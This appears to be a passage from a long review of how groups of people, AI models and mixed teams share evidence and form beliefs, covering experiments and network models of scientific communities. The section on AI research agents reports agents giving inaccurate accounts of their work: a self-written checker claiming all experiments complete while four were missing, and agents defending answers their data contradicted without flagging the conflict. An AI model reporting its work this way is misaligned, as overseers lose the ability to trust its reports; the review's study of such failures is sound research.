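The group with 18 AIs agreed about as well as the one with three, but on a different sort of description. With three AIs, the final wording compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while with 18 it listed triangles and squares. People in the group with 18 AIs were also less happy with the final description, even though they had moved towards it.

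The AIs were copies of one model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. To test whether this stability mattered, Chen and colleagues told the eight AIs in another group to stick to their own wording. Agreement was 9.6% lower than with eight AIs without that instruction. When the researchers used a smaller model that was less consistent from round to round, agreement rose above the all-human level. Whether a group that is one third AI agrees less therefore depends a lot on how the AIs behave.

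These results come from very small samples. The groups had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 human participants, which implies only one group at each AI share. Because members of a group copy one another, a description that happens to catch on early can shape the whole result, and a second group with the same number of AIs might have produced a different one. The recovery at 75% is also partly due to the mix of pairs in that group. More than half were pairs of AIs, which had been similar to each other from the start, and only 5% were pairs of people.

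The task had no true answer either. "Rabbit" and "triangles" are both acceptable descriptions, so greater agreement in this game doesn't mean greater accuracy.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) has a better design for measuring the effect of the AI share. In each room, 20 players repeatedly chose between roads. Either 5, 10 or 15 of the players were AIs, with eight rooms for each number. People knew that some players were AIs but not how many. The AIs and the people reacted to the same warning in opposite ways, so replacing a person with an AI would change more than the size of the human group. However, the rooms that needed more people filled up first, so differences between rooms could partly reflect differences between people who arrived early and late. The game also tests coordination rather than learning about the world.

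Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, chose a question that has a factual answer, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They placed statements for and against on a grid of 25 positions. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it. Participants didn't know which statements came from AIs.

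Disagreement ended at 0.45 in the all-human network and 0.20 in a network that was half AI, on a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. But Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these networks only once. They ran the all-AI network 21 times, and the reported uncertainty implies that its results typically varied by about 0.3 from run to run, which is more than the 0.25 difference between the human and mixed networks. They also asked people to predict what the group would accept, which may differ from what people believed, and nobody scored the final statements for accuracy.

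### Searching for a hidden word

Li and colleagues had mixed groups of people and AI try to guess a hidden word, such as "compass". Each game had ten rounds. In each round, a new player saw the best guess so far and made ten more, receiving a score after each for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. In mixed games, either a person or Gemini 2.5 Flash was randomly chosen to play each round. People didn't know that any guesses might come from an AI.

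The best guess in each round scored 88 on average in mixed groups and 65 in all-AI groups, on a scale where the hidden word would score about 202. All-human groups fell in between. The mixed groups gained their lead in the early and middle rounds, and the all-human groups had caught up by the last two rounds. Adding AIs seems to have sped up the search without improving the final guesses.

Groups made up only of AIs hardly explored. They stayed close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, and only 37% of the words guessed in a game were distinct, compared with 58% in mixed groups. AIs did much better in mixed groups than among their own copies, whereas people performed about the same with or without AIs. A likely explanation is that people supplied more varied starting points and the AIs were good at refining them.

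Mixing two AI models also helped, but less. Groups of Gemini and GPT-5.1 averaged 73, compared with 65 for Gemini alone and 64 for GPT-5.1 alone. Both models are now old, and a newer one might explore more widely.

Cooperation was unusually safe in the game because every score was exact and only the best guess went to the next player. A bad guess could waste a turn but not mislead anyone. A misleading medical trial, by contrast, can look like the best evidence available.

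An earlier experiment by Ueshima and colleagues, which used a similar game, comes closest here to testing an aggregator. Their simple bots combined human guesses, and Li and colleagues report that this helped groups modestly on the easier words.

### When everyone sees the same AI label

Some platforms attach an AI's verdict to news stories to help readers spot false ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, reanalysed a 2022 experiment that shows how such labels affect a group. In each sequence, eleven people took turns judging whether a story was real or fake, and each could see the earlier participants' judgments. The experiment had 480 sequences, covering 40 stories. A third had no AI label, a third showed it before people formed a first impression and a third showed it afterwards.

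The AI correctly judged whether a story was real or fake about 75% of the time, while people's first impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Without a label from the AI, the majority was right in roughly 54% of sequences. With a correct label, this rose to 71%. With a wrong label, it fell well below chance, to 32.5% if people saw the label first and 37.5% if they saw it later.

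Overall, the majority was still right more often with labels than without them, because most labels were correct. Across correct and incorrect labels, the majority was right in about 61% to 63% of sequences, well short of the 75% that people would have achieved by always following the AI.

The evidence on wrong labels is fairly limited. The AI was 75% accurate on 40 stories, so it was wrong about ten, and four groups judged each of those ten under each condition. That gives 40 sequences per condition, and the difference between 32.5% and 37.5% is two sequences. Agreement with the label ranged from 12% to 100% across stories, so a few unusual stories could have had a large influence.

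### Why a more trusted AI is harder to correct

Lu and colleagues explain the result with a cascade model, in which people see one another's verdicts but not the impressions behind them. Suppose readers' impressions are right 70% of the time, readers know the AI is somewhat less reliable, and the AI has labeled a story wrongly. The first reader trusts their own impression over the label. If that reader agrees with the label, the label and the verdict together outweigh any later reader's impression, so everyone else accepts the wrong label. If the first two readers both disagree with the label, everyone after them rejects it too. If the first disagrees and the second agrees, their verdicts cancel out, and the third reader is in the same position as the first.

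With q for the accuracy of a reader's impression, the chance that the group corrects the label is

q² / (1 − q(1 − q))

which is 62% when q is 0.7. But if readers think that the AI is more reliable than they are, the first follows the label whatever their own impression, and so does everyone after. The chance of correction drops to zero. Greater trust protects correct labels completely and makes wrong ones impossible to overturn.

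The people in the experiment followed the label less often than a perfectly rational reader would. Given the accuracies above, such a reader would treat one label as worth about 18 first impressions and always follow it. All eleven people matched the label in only 4% of sequences when it came first and 12% when it came later. Where Lu and colleagues could measure it, the average person gave the label about half as much weight as their own impression, but as much as three or four earlier verdicts. About one person in five weighted the label at least as heavily as their own impression.

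People who distrust a good AI lose accuracy, but they also keep it possible for someone to correct the AI. In this experiment they lost a lot of accuracy because their own impressions contained so little information. Experts would probably lose less, because their impressions are more informative.

Lu and colleagues simulated several remedies, including giving each reader a label from a different AI. When the AIs were right 85% of the time and the readers were a mix of trusting and sceptical, this raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99%. But the simulation assumed that the AIs made independent mistakes. Real models tend to share errors, so the gain would probably be much smaller in practice.

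A majority is also weaker evidence than it looks when everyone in it has seen the same AI's verdict. The same would be true on Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate corrections to posts, if many raters first asked the same chatbot. If many users of a forecasting platform did this, their average forecast would be less reliable than you would expect from the number of forecasters. Spiro's test for a shared AI bias on Metaculus came too early to settle whether this has happened.

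### Drawing out what only one person knows

An AI can also help a group without giving an opinion on the question. Groups often make bad decisions because members keep discussing facts they all know and never hear the facts that only one of them knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the best option is clear only after members combine their private facts. These tasks come close to measuring the learning gap directly, because the researchers know what the pooled information supports.

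In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The 30 facts together favoured one city, but the facts each member had favoured the same worse city. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator and knew it was an AI. It had none of the facts, and its job was to get everyone to share what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons.

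Groups with the AI mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61% of groups with the AI, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. Only 23% of groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of those with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Missing facts only partly explain why groups failed to choose the best city. If groups had simply counted the pros and cons they had mentioned, 63% of those with the AI would have chosen it. Across all the groups, favourable facts about the inferior city were linked to the final choice nearly twice as strongly as favourable facts about the best one. This looks like confirmation bias, although Alsobay and colleagues caution that the analysis is descriptive.

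Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Their facilitator, GPT-5, didn't know the candidates' ratings either. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The right candidate was chosen by 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%) and by 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of two versions with one, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

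Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. The AI also made unanimous votes much more common, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from winning over a single dissenter in groups whose majority was already right. Sharing more facts probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Of the six private facts about the best candidate, groups revealed an average of 1.7 without the AI, 2.3 when it wrote to everyone and 1.9 when it wrote privately. Only the increase to 2.3 was statistically significant, yet accuracy was the same in both AI conditions.

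Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two experiments' results differ. By a rough calculation, the results of Alsobay and colleagues are compatible with anything from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, which excludes the 24-point gain that Córdova and colleagues found. One plausible reason is that members of the hiring groups started with information that favoured different candidates. They had to compare reasons to reach any agreement, whereas the groups choosing a city could agree at once on the wrong one. But the hiring groups were also smaller and had a newer AI that chose when to intervene and challenged early agreement. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

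Both experiments used strangers in short text chats. A facilitator may have less effect on colleagues who already know which of them tends to be right or has the power to decide.

### Discussing a debate with AI colleagues

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human, AI and mixed panels of judges. Each judge read a debate between two AIs about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic and decided which side was right. Researchers have proposed such debates as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

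Reading a debate raised the accuracy of people judging alone from 41.3% to 57.6%, even though the same AI model argued both sides. People who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one answer were no more accurate afterwards than before, so hearing both sides helped.

Discussion changed judges' accuracy very little. In groups of two to four people, 63.0% were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking it over. In mixed panels of one person and two AIs, the human judges' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after discussion, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had told each AI which side to defend, so the AIs acted more like extra debaters than colleagues with their own judgement, and the mixed panels can't show what an independent AI judge would add.

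A simple vote did as well as discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers after the debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's answers counted for more. Individual answers were right about 61% of the time, so voting added only a little to the accuracy people had reached after the debate. Discussion helped panels of seven AI judges when the judges were different models, but not when they were all copies of one model.

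### How the results compare with the models

| Prediction | Result in mixed groups | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Variety keeps a search from ending too early | Li and colleagues found that groups with people in them explored more and scored higher than copies of one AI | Supported, although all-human groups eventually caught up with mixed ones |
| Stubborn members gain influence and can prevent agreement | Chen and colleagues got both effects by telling AIs to keep their wording | Supported by very few groups |
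| People give less weight to those who differ from them | People in the same experiment preferred descriptions close to their own | Supported by a questionnaire |
| Everyone follows a shared signal that is more reliable than their own impression | Lu and colleagues found that labels pulled groups in the AI's direction, but rarely all the way | Right direction, much too strong |
| A participant with no evidence can change only how much each opinion counts | Córdova and colleagues found better decisions with an AI that knew none of the facts | Contradicted if private facts can stay hidden |
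| An aggregator that everyone consults brings opinions together | Gaubert and colleagues found less disagreement in a half-AI network | Untested, since the AIs were ordinary members and there was only one run |

The facilitation result points to a gap in the basic models, where inquirers always share their results or opinions. Real people forget facts, assume that others already know them, or don't want to interrupt. An AI can therefore make more evidence available, without having any of its own, by asking the right person a question. Alsobay and colleagues' experiment shows that people must also use that evidence, which inquirers in the bandit model always do.

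Chen and colleagues also found a kind of distrust that the models leave out. In their questionnaire, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, even after allowing for how similar it was to their own. In the distrust model, by contrast, trust in a colleague depends only on that colleague's credence. The reluctance seemed to vanish in the group with 18 AIs, but that group had only six people. If this reluctance is real, hiding which members are AIs would increase their influence, and revealing it would reduce the influence of accurate AIs as well as inaccurate ones.

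The mechanism behind the Zollman effect remains untested in mixed groups. None of these experiments offered people an uncertain option they could learn about only by trying, so none could show whether an honest AI would help a group return to a good idea it had abandoned too soon. None of the experiments with language models varied how densely the members of a mixed group were connected, retrained an AI on its group's writing, or had an AI pass on only the true results that favoured one side.

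## Do language models revise beliefs as the theory assumes?

Inquirers in the bandit model update by Bayes' rule, and those in the averaging model move partway towards the opinions they hear. Nobody trains language models to follow either rule, so a modeller who treats an AI as one of these inquirers is guessing how it will behave. Several recent experiments have tested that guess, mostly in groups containing only AIs.

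### How far one opinion moves another

Dhayalkar based the simulations of stubborn agents on a direct measurement of how eight small models update their credences. Each model saw a claim and a chat history in which it seemed to have already given a credence, such as 40%. It then learned that another participant's estimate was, say, 80%, and had to give a new credence as a two-digit number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so Dhayalkar could average all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If a model had a 60% chance of writing "70" and a 40% chance of writing "80", its credence would be 74%.

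The experiment used 45 claims. A third were true, a third were popular falsehoods (such as that goldfish have a three-second memory) and a third were unsettled. Combining these with different starting credences, peer credences and wordings gave 73,080 exchanges. Dhayalkar summarised a peer's influence with a "realised weight":

λ = (new credence − old credence) / (peer's credence − old credence)

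If a model starts at 0.4 and its peer is at 0.8, the possibilities look like this:

| New credence | λ | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | Ignored the peer |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Moved halfway, as in the averaging model |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | Overshot the peer |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | Moved away from the peer |

The averaging model allows only values of λ from 0 to 1. When the two credences were at least 0.30 apart, λ was negative in 5% to 24% of exchanges, depending on the language model. Across all exchanges, 22% to 68% of new credences fell outside the range between the language model's old credence and the peer's.

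Peers caused only some of this. The models also changed their credences when the user asked them to reconsider without mentioning a peer. Adjusting for that drift left between 4% and 38% of new credences outside the range.

These results count against averaging, but not necessarily against Bayes' rule. Suppose two inquirers both give a claim a probability of 0.5, then gather independent evidence that raises one to 0.9 and the other to 0.6. Both sets of evidence support the claim, so if the inquirers pool their evidence, both should end at about 0.93. The first inquirer then has a λ of about −0.1 and the second a λ of about 1.1. An inquirer who follows Bayes' rule can therefore move away from a colleague who agrees less strongly.

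The drift on false claims is harder to defend. The smallest model, a version of Qwen2.5, raised its credence by an average of 0.23 on true claims and 0.25 on false ones, so what it read increased its credence whether or not the claim was true. Llama-3.1 did much better, raising its credence by 0.19 on true claims and lowering it by 0.09 on false ones.

### Ten thousand simulated members

In each of the 30 rounds of Dhayalkar's simulations, every member heard the credence of one randomly chosen neighbour and revised its own according to these measurements. With four of the eight models, the populations usually came to believe the false claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains. Smaller groups of twelve real AI agents gave similar results. After eight rounds, groups based on the largest Qwen model had an average credence of 0.73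 in the false claims, compared with 0.14 for Llama-3.1.

A small lean can do this because it builds up over many rounds. A rise of 0.02 in average credence would be hard to notice in a single exchange, but 30 such rounds would take a population from 0.3 to 0.9. A larger model wasn't always safer, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted the false claims and the 3-billion-parameter one rejected them. Two false claims are too few to show how often such populations come to accept falsehoods.

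The wiring of the network explained essentially none of the variation in the final average, and Dhayalkar concludes that a designer's choice of network hardly matters. But the averaging model would predict much the same here, because 10,000 members who start with random opinions should end up near their starting average on almost any of these networks. The wiring mainly affects how fast they get there. More surprisingly, the starting average hardly mattered for some language models. With the two smallest, populations that started at 0.3 ended in the same place as those that started at 0.7.

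### When the wiring does matter

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a small model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked whether it accepted the forecast too. The probability of acceptance stayed low until enough peers had accepted, then rose steeply. A plausible forecast needed about three peers if they were experts and nine if they were unreliable.

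They then put 30 such agents on networks with the same number of links. When an agent's neighbours tended to be linked to one another, a forecast of borderline plausibility reached 67% of agents on average, compared with 43% when links were close to random. Clusters help a forecast spread because some agents accept it only after several neighbours have, which is more likely to happen within a cluster. Dhayalkar's agents heard from only one neighbour at a time, so this kind of reinforcement couldn't occur.

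The threshold may result partly from the instructions. The standard prompt told the agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. Agents told to be highly sceptical never accepted the forecast, however many of their peers had accepted it.

An agent's position in the network can matter too. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), which used Gemini 3.5 Flash, errors that began with central agents spread faster and further than errors that began at the edge, which often stayed there. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) found that the spread of true answers depended on the network, on which models held influential positions, and on how capable the models were.

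The mix of models in a group may matter more than the roles they are assigned. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents discussed statements about which drugs treat which conditions. Telling copies of one general model that they were chemists, physicians and so on made their beliefs fluctuate more but barely changed how much they agreed. When the group included models with specialist training, the share of agents holding the most common view rose by 17 to 19 percentage points during the discussion, from about 70%. Matching an agent's job title to its training made no detectable difference. The simulations measured agreement rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether the medical specialists led the others to the right answers.

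### What larger models can do

The models in Dhayalkar's experiment had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and had to answer immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) suggests that the requirement to answer immediately matters a great deal. The models it tested violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but calculated nearly exact credences from ten pieces of evidence when they reasoned first. By writing code, they could also handle problems that have no exact formula.

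A current AI can therefore do the updating that the bandit model requires, at least when the task is posed as a probability problem. We know less about how it responds to a colleague's opinion in ordinary conversation. Researchers can't easily repeat Dhayalkar's measurement on leading models, because companies often don't release all the token probabilities it needs.

An AI must also choose which option to test. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models didn't reliably explore in bandit problems without special prompting. Reasoning models came closer to human behaviour, but did less well when the odds changed over time. The failure to explore fits the theory, since inquirers in the basic bandit model never explore either.

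### Discussion helps different models more than copies

Exchanges between AIs can also make them more accurate. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast the answers to 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and revise. Groups made up of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced their error by about 4%, while groups of three copies of the same model didn't improve. The gain is small, and it would fall just short of statistical significance after a strict correction for the study's four comparisons.

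Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found stronger evidence using small models from three companies. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, judged scientific papers, looked for sabotage by an AI agent and forecast World Cup results. On all four tasks, the answer a group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. Discussion reduced the squared error of the jar estimates by 16%. Groups made up of copies of a single model gained nothing on the two tasks where the researchers tested them.

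The best single model still beat the mixed group on three of the four tasks. But Google's model was best on the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's was best on the paper task, so a mixed group is most useful when nobody knows in advance which model will do best.

Discussion helped these groups but led some of Dhayalkar's into false beliefs. One likely reason is that these groups mixed different models, since copies of one model share its bias. Dhayalkar's agents also exchanged only a number and a short phrase about confidence, which gave listeners no reasoning to check. In the jar experiment, seeing the other models' numbers helped, but discussing them helped more.

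Exchanging reasons doesn't seem to be enough without variety among the models, since copies of the same model that exchanged reasons still gained nothing. The number of rounds may also matter, because a small shared bias can build up more over 30 rounds than in one exchange of forecasts. None of these experiments varied all three factors with the same models, so we can't yet tell how much each contributes.

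### Facts that stay with one member

An AI group can also fail because its members don't share what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks, like those researchers have used with mixed groups. In one task, four agents choose where to send people during an evacuation. All four know that one town has hotels ready, but only one knows that a dam is about to release water into the river evacuees would have to cross to get there.

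After discussion, groups of AI agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact. On those same tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a single GPT-4.1 agent that had every fact.

The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. When every agent had to state everything it knew in the first round, accuracy on a set of 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1's accuracy also rose to 80% under a lighter rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts, give a reason why the favourite might be wrong, and then sum up the evidence before voting. Under this rule, the agents were not told that they had different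 information.

Bigger groups tended to do worse. GPT-4.1 was right 51% of the time in groups of three and 2% in groups of seven, although the two group sizes were given different tasks. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may share more, but models that reasoned better alone weren't reliably better in groups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that an agent takes in only part of what others send it, so standard network models overstate how much information a group of AIs pools.

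### AI researchers and their own results

The bandit model assumes that an inquirer who runs a study learns from it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested this in more than 25,000 runs by AI research agents, on tasks ranging from molecular simulations to identifying unknown chemicals. They analysed traces, the written records of what an agent did and why. In 68% of traces, the agent at least once obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71% it never revised a belief, and in 26% it revised one because a result contradicted it.

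Ignoring a result may be harmless when an agent is just carrying out a fixed procedure, but agents also ignored results in 60% of traces on tasks that required testing hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the study, labelled the steps in the traces. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b, and all three are now old.

Newer models still have some of these problems. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check whether it had run every planned experiment. It based the program on an incomplete list, so the program reported 41 of 41 complete while four were missing. The agent kept relying on the program in later reviews. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes an agent that used its data to reject a false claim the researchers had planted, then defended its own method with three claims that the same data contradicted.

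In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, by altering the data behind 18 biology questions. The Claude agents were 95% accurate with the original data, but still 83% accurate with no data. When the researchers changed the data to support a different answer, the agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene that had been the right answer was missing, because the researchers had deleted it, but chose it anyway.

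A scientist might also distrust data that contradict well-established biology, and relying on background knowledge often makes an individual's answer more accurate. But most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. This omission is a problem for a community, because readers who mistake the answer for a new finding will count existing knowledge twice.

An agent's report of the accepted answer is weaker evidence if the agent often gives that answer when its data support another. Suppose an agent reports the accepted answer 95% of the time when its data support it and 30% of the time when they support another. Its report of that answer then multiplies the odds that the data support it by about 3. If the 30% were 5%, the report would multiply the odds by 19.

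Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the problem. On the ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, and the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. A laboratory could do the same before giving data to an AI analyst.

Separate groups of AI research agents can also check one another. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe about 10,000 such agents that their company runs. One lab of agents reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Several labs that exchanged no messages tested the underlying claim and didn't all reach the same answer, so the human in charge called for further work to settle it. This is much closer to independent testing than a discussion among copies is, though the company hasn't yet compared this arrangement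 with others that have the same computing power.

### Which predictions for mixed groups are weaker?

The averaging model's central prediction is that a group's final opinion is a weighted average of its members' starting opinions. This becomes doubtful if even one influential member is an AI with a steady bias in one direction. Suppose the AI in the aggregator model adds 0.01 to its output at every update. If people rely on it for 20% of each new opinion and it updates slowly (ρ = 0.9), the group's belief eventually rises by about 0.007 per round, or 0.2 over 30 rounds. With fast updating (ρ = 0.1), it rises by about 0.002 per round. Slow updating helped preserve people's early information in the original model, but here it gives the AI's bias more influence.

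The case for adding AI experimenters is also somewhat weaker, because an AI's trials contribute less evidence if its conclusions partly repeat what it learned in training. If the AI publishes its raw results, readers can avoid this problem by updating on those instead of on its conclusions.

The Zollman effect has not been tested in these AI groups or in the mixed ones. An AI that ignores discouraging results might keep a good option under investigation, as biased inquirers do in Gabriel and O'Connor's model. But copies of one AI would probably all persist with the same option, so they would preserve little diversity.

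Predictions that a group will recover from a mistake also need testing with AI members. When Banerjee and Moghaddas added stubborn agents to a group, the other agents eventually adopted the stubborn agents' belief and kept it after the researchers removed that influence. The effect was strongest for the least plausible forecasts. But the agents received only one another's opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether new evidence would have changed their beliefs.

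## How robust are the model results?

Many of the conclusions so far rest on simulations of very simple inquirers. A result is robust if it still holds when the model's assumptions change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways to test this. A parameter test changes a model's numbers, such as the size of the group. A structural test changes one of its assumptions, such as what inquirers tell one another. A representational test switches to another kind of model, such as one where inquirers exchange arguments instead of choosing between gambles.

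### Changing a number

Rosenstock and colleagues ran a parameter test when they found that the Zollman effect appears only on hard problems. Another example comes from Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, where ten simulated inquirers investigate a true hypothesis for 100 rounds. In each round, everyone runs one test, which gives the right answer with probability f. In some runs, each inquirer also has a personal bias δ, between −0.1 and 0.1, which distorts how they read every result. The average change in log-odds per result is then

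(2f − 1) × ln(f/(1 − f)) + δ

If f is 0.55, the first term is only 0.02. Anyone with a bias below −0.02, about 40% of inquirers, therefore drifts towards the false answer, and seeing more results speeds up the drift. If f is 0.65, the first term is 0.19, which outweighs even the strongest bias. The turning point is at an f of about 0.61. In Assaad's simulations with biased inquirers and weak evidence, groups that shared all their results did worse than groups that shared nothing.

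### Changing one assumption

Assaad also kept the evidence the same and changed only what inquirers told their neighbours. They shared their test results, their degrees of belief, a yes-or-no verdict, or nothing. This is how the four kinds of group ranked for accuracy:

| What inquirers shared | Unbiased inquirers | Biased inquirers with weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Best | Third |
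| Degrees of belief, which neighbours averaged | Second | Best |
| Nothing | Third | Second |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | Worst | Worst |

Averaging helps biased inquirers because their biases point in different directions and partly cancel out. Sharing verdicts works badly because listeners count every verdict they hear, in every round, as a new test result. Even an unbiased inquirer with only two neighbours, the fewest in the simulations, hears two verdicts for every test they run. Once everybody leans towards "no", even an unbroken run of favourable tests can't change anyone's mind.

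This trap arises partly because listeners count the same verdict repeatedly, which more careful listeners would avoid. Assaad also averaged the results over networks in which people had two to eight neighbours, so the study compares sharing with not sharing and doesn't settle whether many links are better than few. The study doesn't include AI, but it suggests that an AI that passes on results or states its credence is safer than one that gives only a verdict.

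### Changing the kind of model

*Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) models science as a debate among three theories. Each theory consists of 85 arguments, which scientists discover gradually. Arguments in one theory can attack those in another, but an attacked argument still counts as defended if its own theory contains a defended argument against the attacker. Only the best theory can defend all 85 of its arguments. Scientists favour the theory that, as far as they know, has the most defended arguments.

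The ulcer case shows how this differs from the bandit model. Palmer's study was an attack on the bacterial theory, and the reply was that its stain was weak. A scientist who has heard the attack but not the reply will underrate the bacterial theory. In the bandit model, missing information can help, because a scientist who doesn't see an unlucky study may keep working on the right idea.

Borg and colleagues put the scientists in research teams of up to five, which pooled their findings every week. Each scientist also had a 30%, 50% or 100% chance of exchanging findings with someone from another team that week, which took a day away from research. In communities of up to 20, extra exchanges made little difference. In communities of 30 or more, they made agreement on the best theory more likely and hardly slowed the community down. There was no Zollman effect, even when one of the rival theories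 was strong. The result for speed was less robust, because communities that communicated less finished sooner when each exchange took three days.

Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, gives two reasons for the difference. Scientists in the argument model learn about rival theories while working on their own, and they need to know much of the debate to judge any theory well. A third possible reason is caution, since the scientists could stay with a theory for ten evaluations after it stopped looking best. Šešelja reports that adding caution alone to Zollman's model removed the cycle's advantage.

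The networks differ too, because even the most sociable scientists in the argument model had far fewer contacts than members of a complete network. The comparison therefore shows that extra links are not harmful in every model, but not which difference removed the harm.

Findings about confirmation bias also depend on the kind of model. De Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024), in *An agent-based model of myside bias in scientific debates*, found that biased communities were less successful than unbiased ones but less polarized. In Gabriel and O'Connor's bandit model, moderate bias made groups more successful, while a strict version split them. Neither model alone is enough to conclude that an AI that strengthens its users' biases helps or harms a community.

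### Laboratory tests with people

*Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2005) describes experiments in which people guessed numbers and received scores that their network neighbours could also see. When the problem had a single best answer that was easy to approach step by step, groups found it fastest if everyone saw all the guesses. On harder problems, according to a press release on Newswise, groups did better in a "small-world" network, made up of close-knit clusters with a few links between them. Goldstone attributed this to the clusters being able to pursue different answers.

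*Collective minds* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups of six to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels of difficulty. Some groups worked as a single team, while others split into three pairs that swapped members twice. The groups that worked in pairs reached higher levels, which agrees with the results of the data science competitions in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*.

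Winter Mason and Duncan Watts compared eight networks in a 2012 experiment and found that the more efficient ones did better. Šešelja reports this result, as do Barkoczi and Galesic in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, but Zollman's review lists the experiment among those where limiting information could help. Šešelja attributes the result to participants being able to keep searching on their own after copying a good solution. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated ten networks and could make either the more or the less efficient ones do better by changing how members learned from one another. Similarly, in the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?*, groups that collaborated for at least one round before they began copying did better when fully connected than when arranged in a line.

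In the experiments, as in the models, sparse links can help on hard problems by delaying imitation. But the experiments did not test the Zollman effect directly. According to Zollman's review, the network experiments used landscape-style searches, and many of the experiments on the choice between exploring and exploiting studied people acting alone. A direct test would need about 160 groups of ten for each of the two networks, or 3,200 people in all, to detect the difference between the 89% and 97% success rates in Zollman's simulations.

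Zollman also reviews experiments in which people announce their guesses one after another. These groups waste information much as the cascade model predicts, but individuals don't behave quite as it assumes. Some trust their own evidence when the model assumes they would follow the others, which helps those who guess later. In other experiments, many people adopted the majority view among their neighbours. A model can therefore predict how human groups behave even if some of its assumptions about individuals are wrong, and such a model may fail once an AI replaces some of the people.

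### What can an idealised model show?

Some critics hold that simple models establish only that something could happen. Šešelja makes this criticism more precise, arguing that Zollman's original simulations showed that dense communication could lead a community to abandon the better theory, but not under what conditions. Later studies identified some of these conditions: the problem is hard, nothing else keeps scientists' choices diverse, and scientists learn nothing about one theory by working on its rival. This work describes a possible cause more fully, but it doesn't show that dense communication delayed acceptance of the bacterial theory of ulcers.

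Some want modellers to check a model against data before they use it to explain history or advise policy makers. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman reply that a model can work like a thought experiment, for which plausible assumptions and historical examples may be enough. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner defend their propaganda model by saying that it identifies a possible cause worth looking for. The model gives historians a reason to find out which studies policy makers saw.

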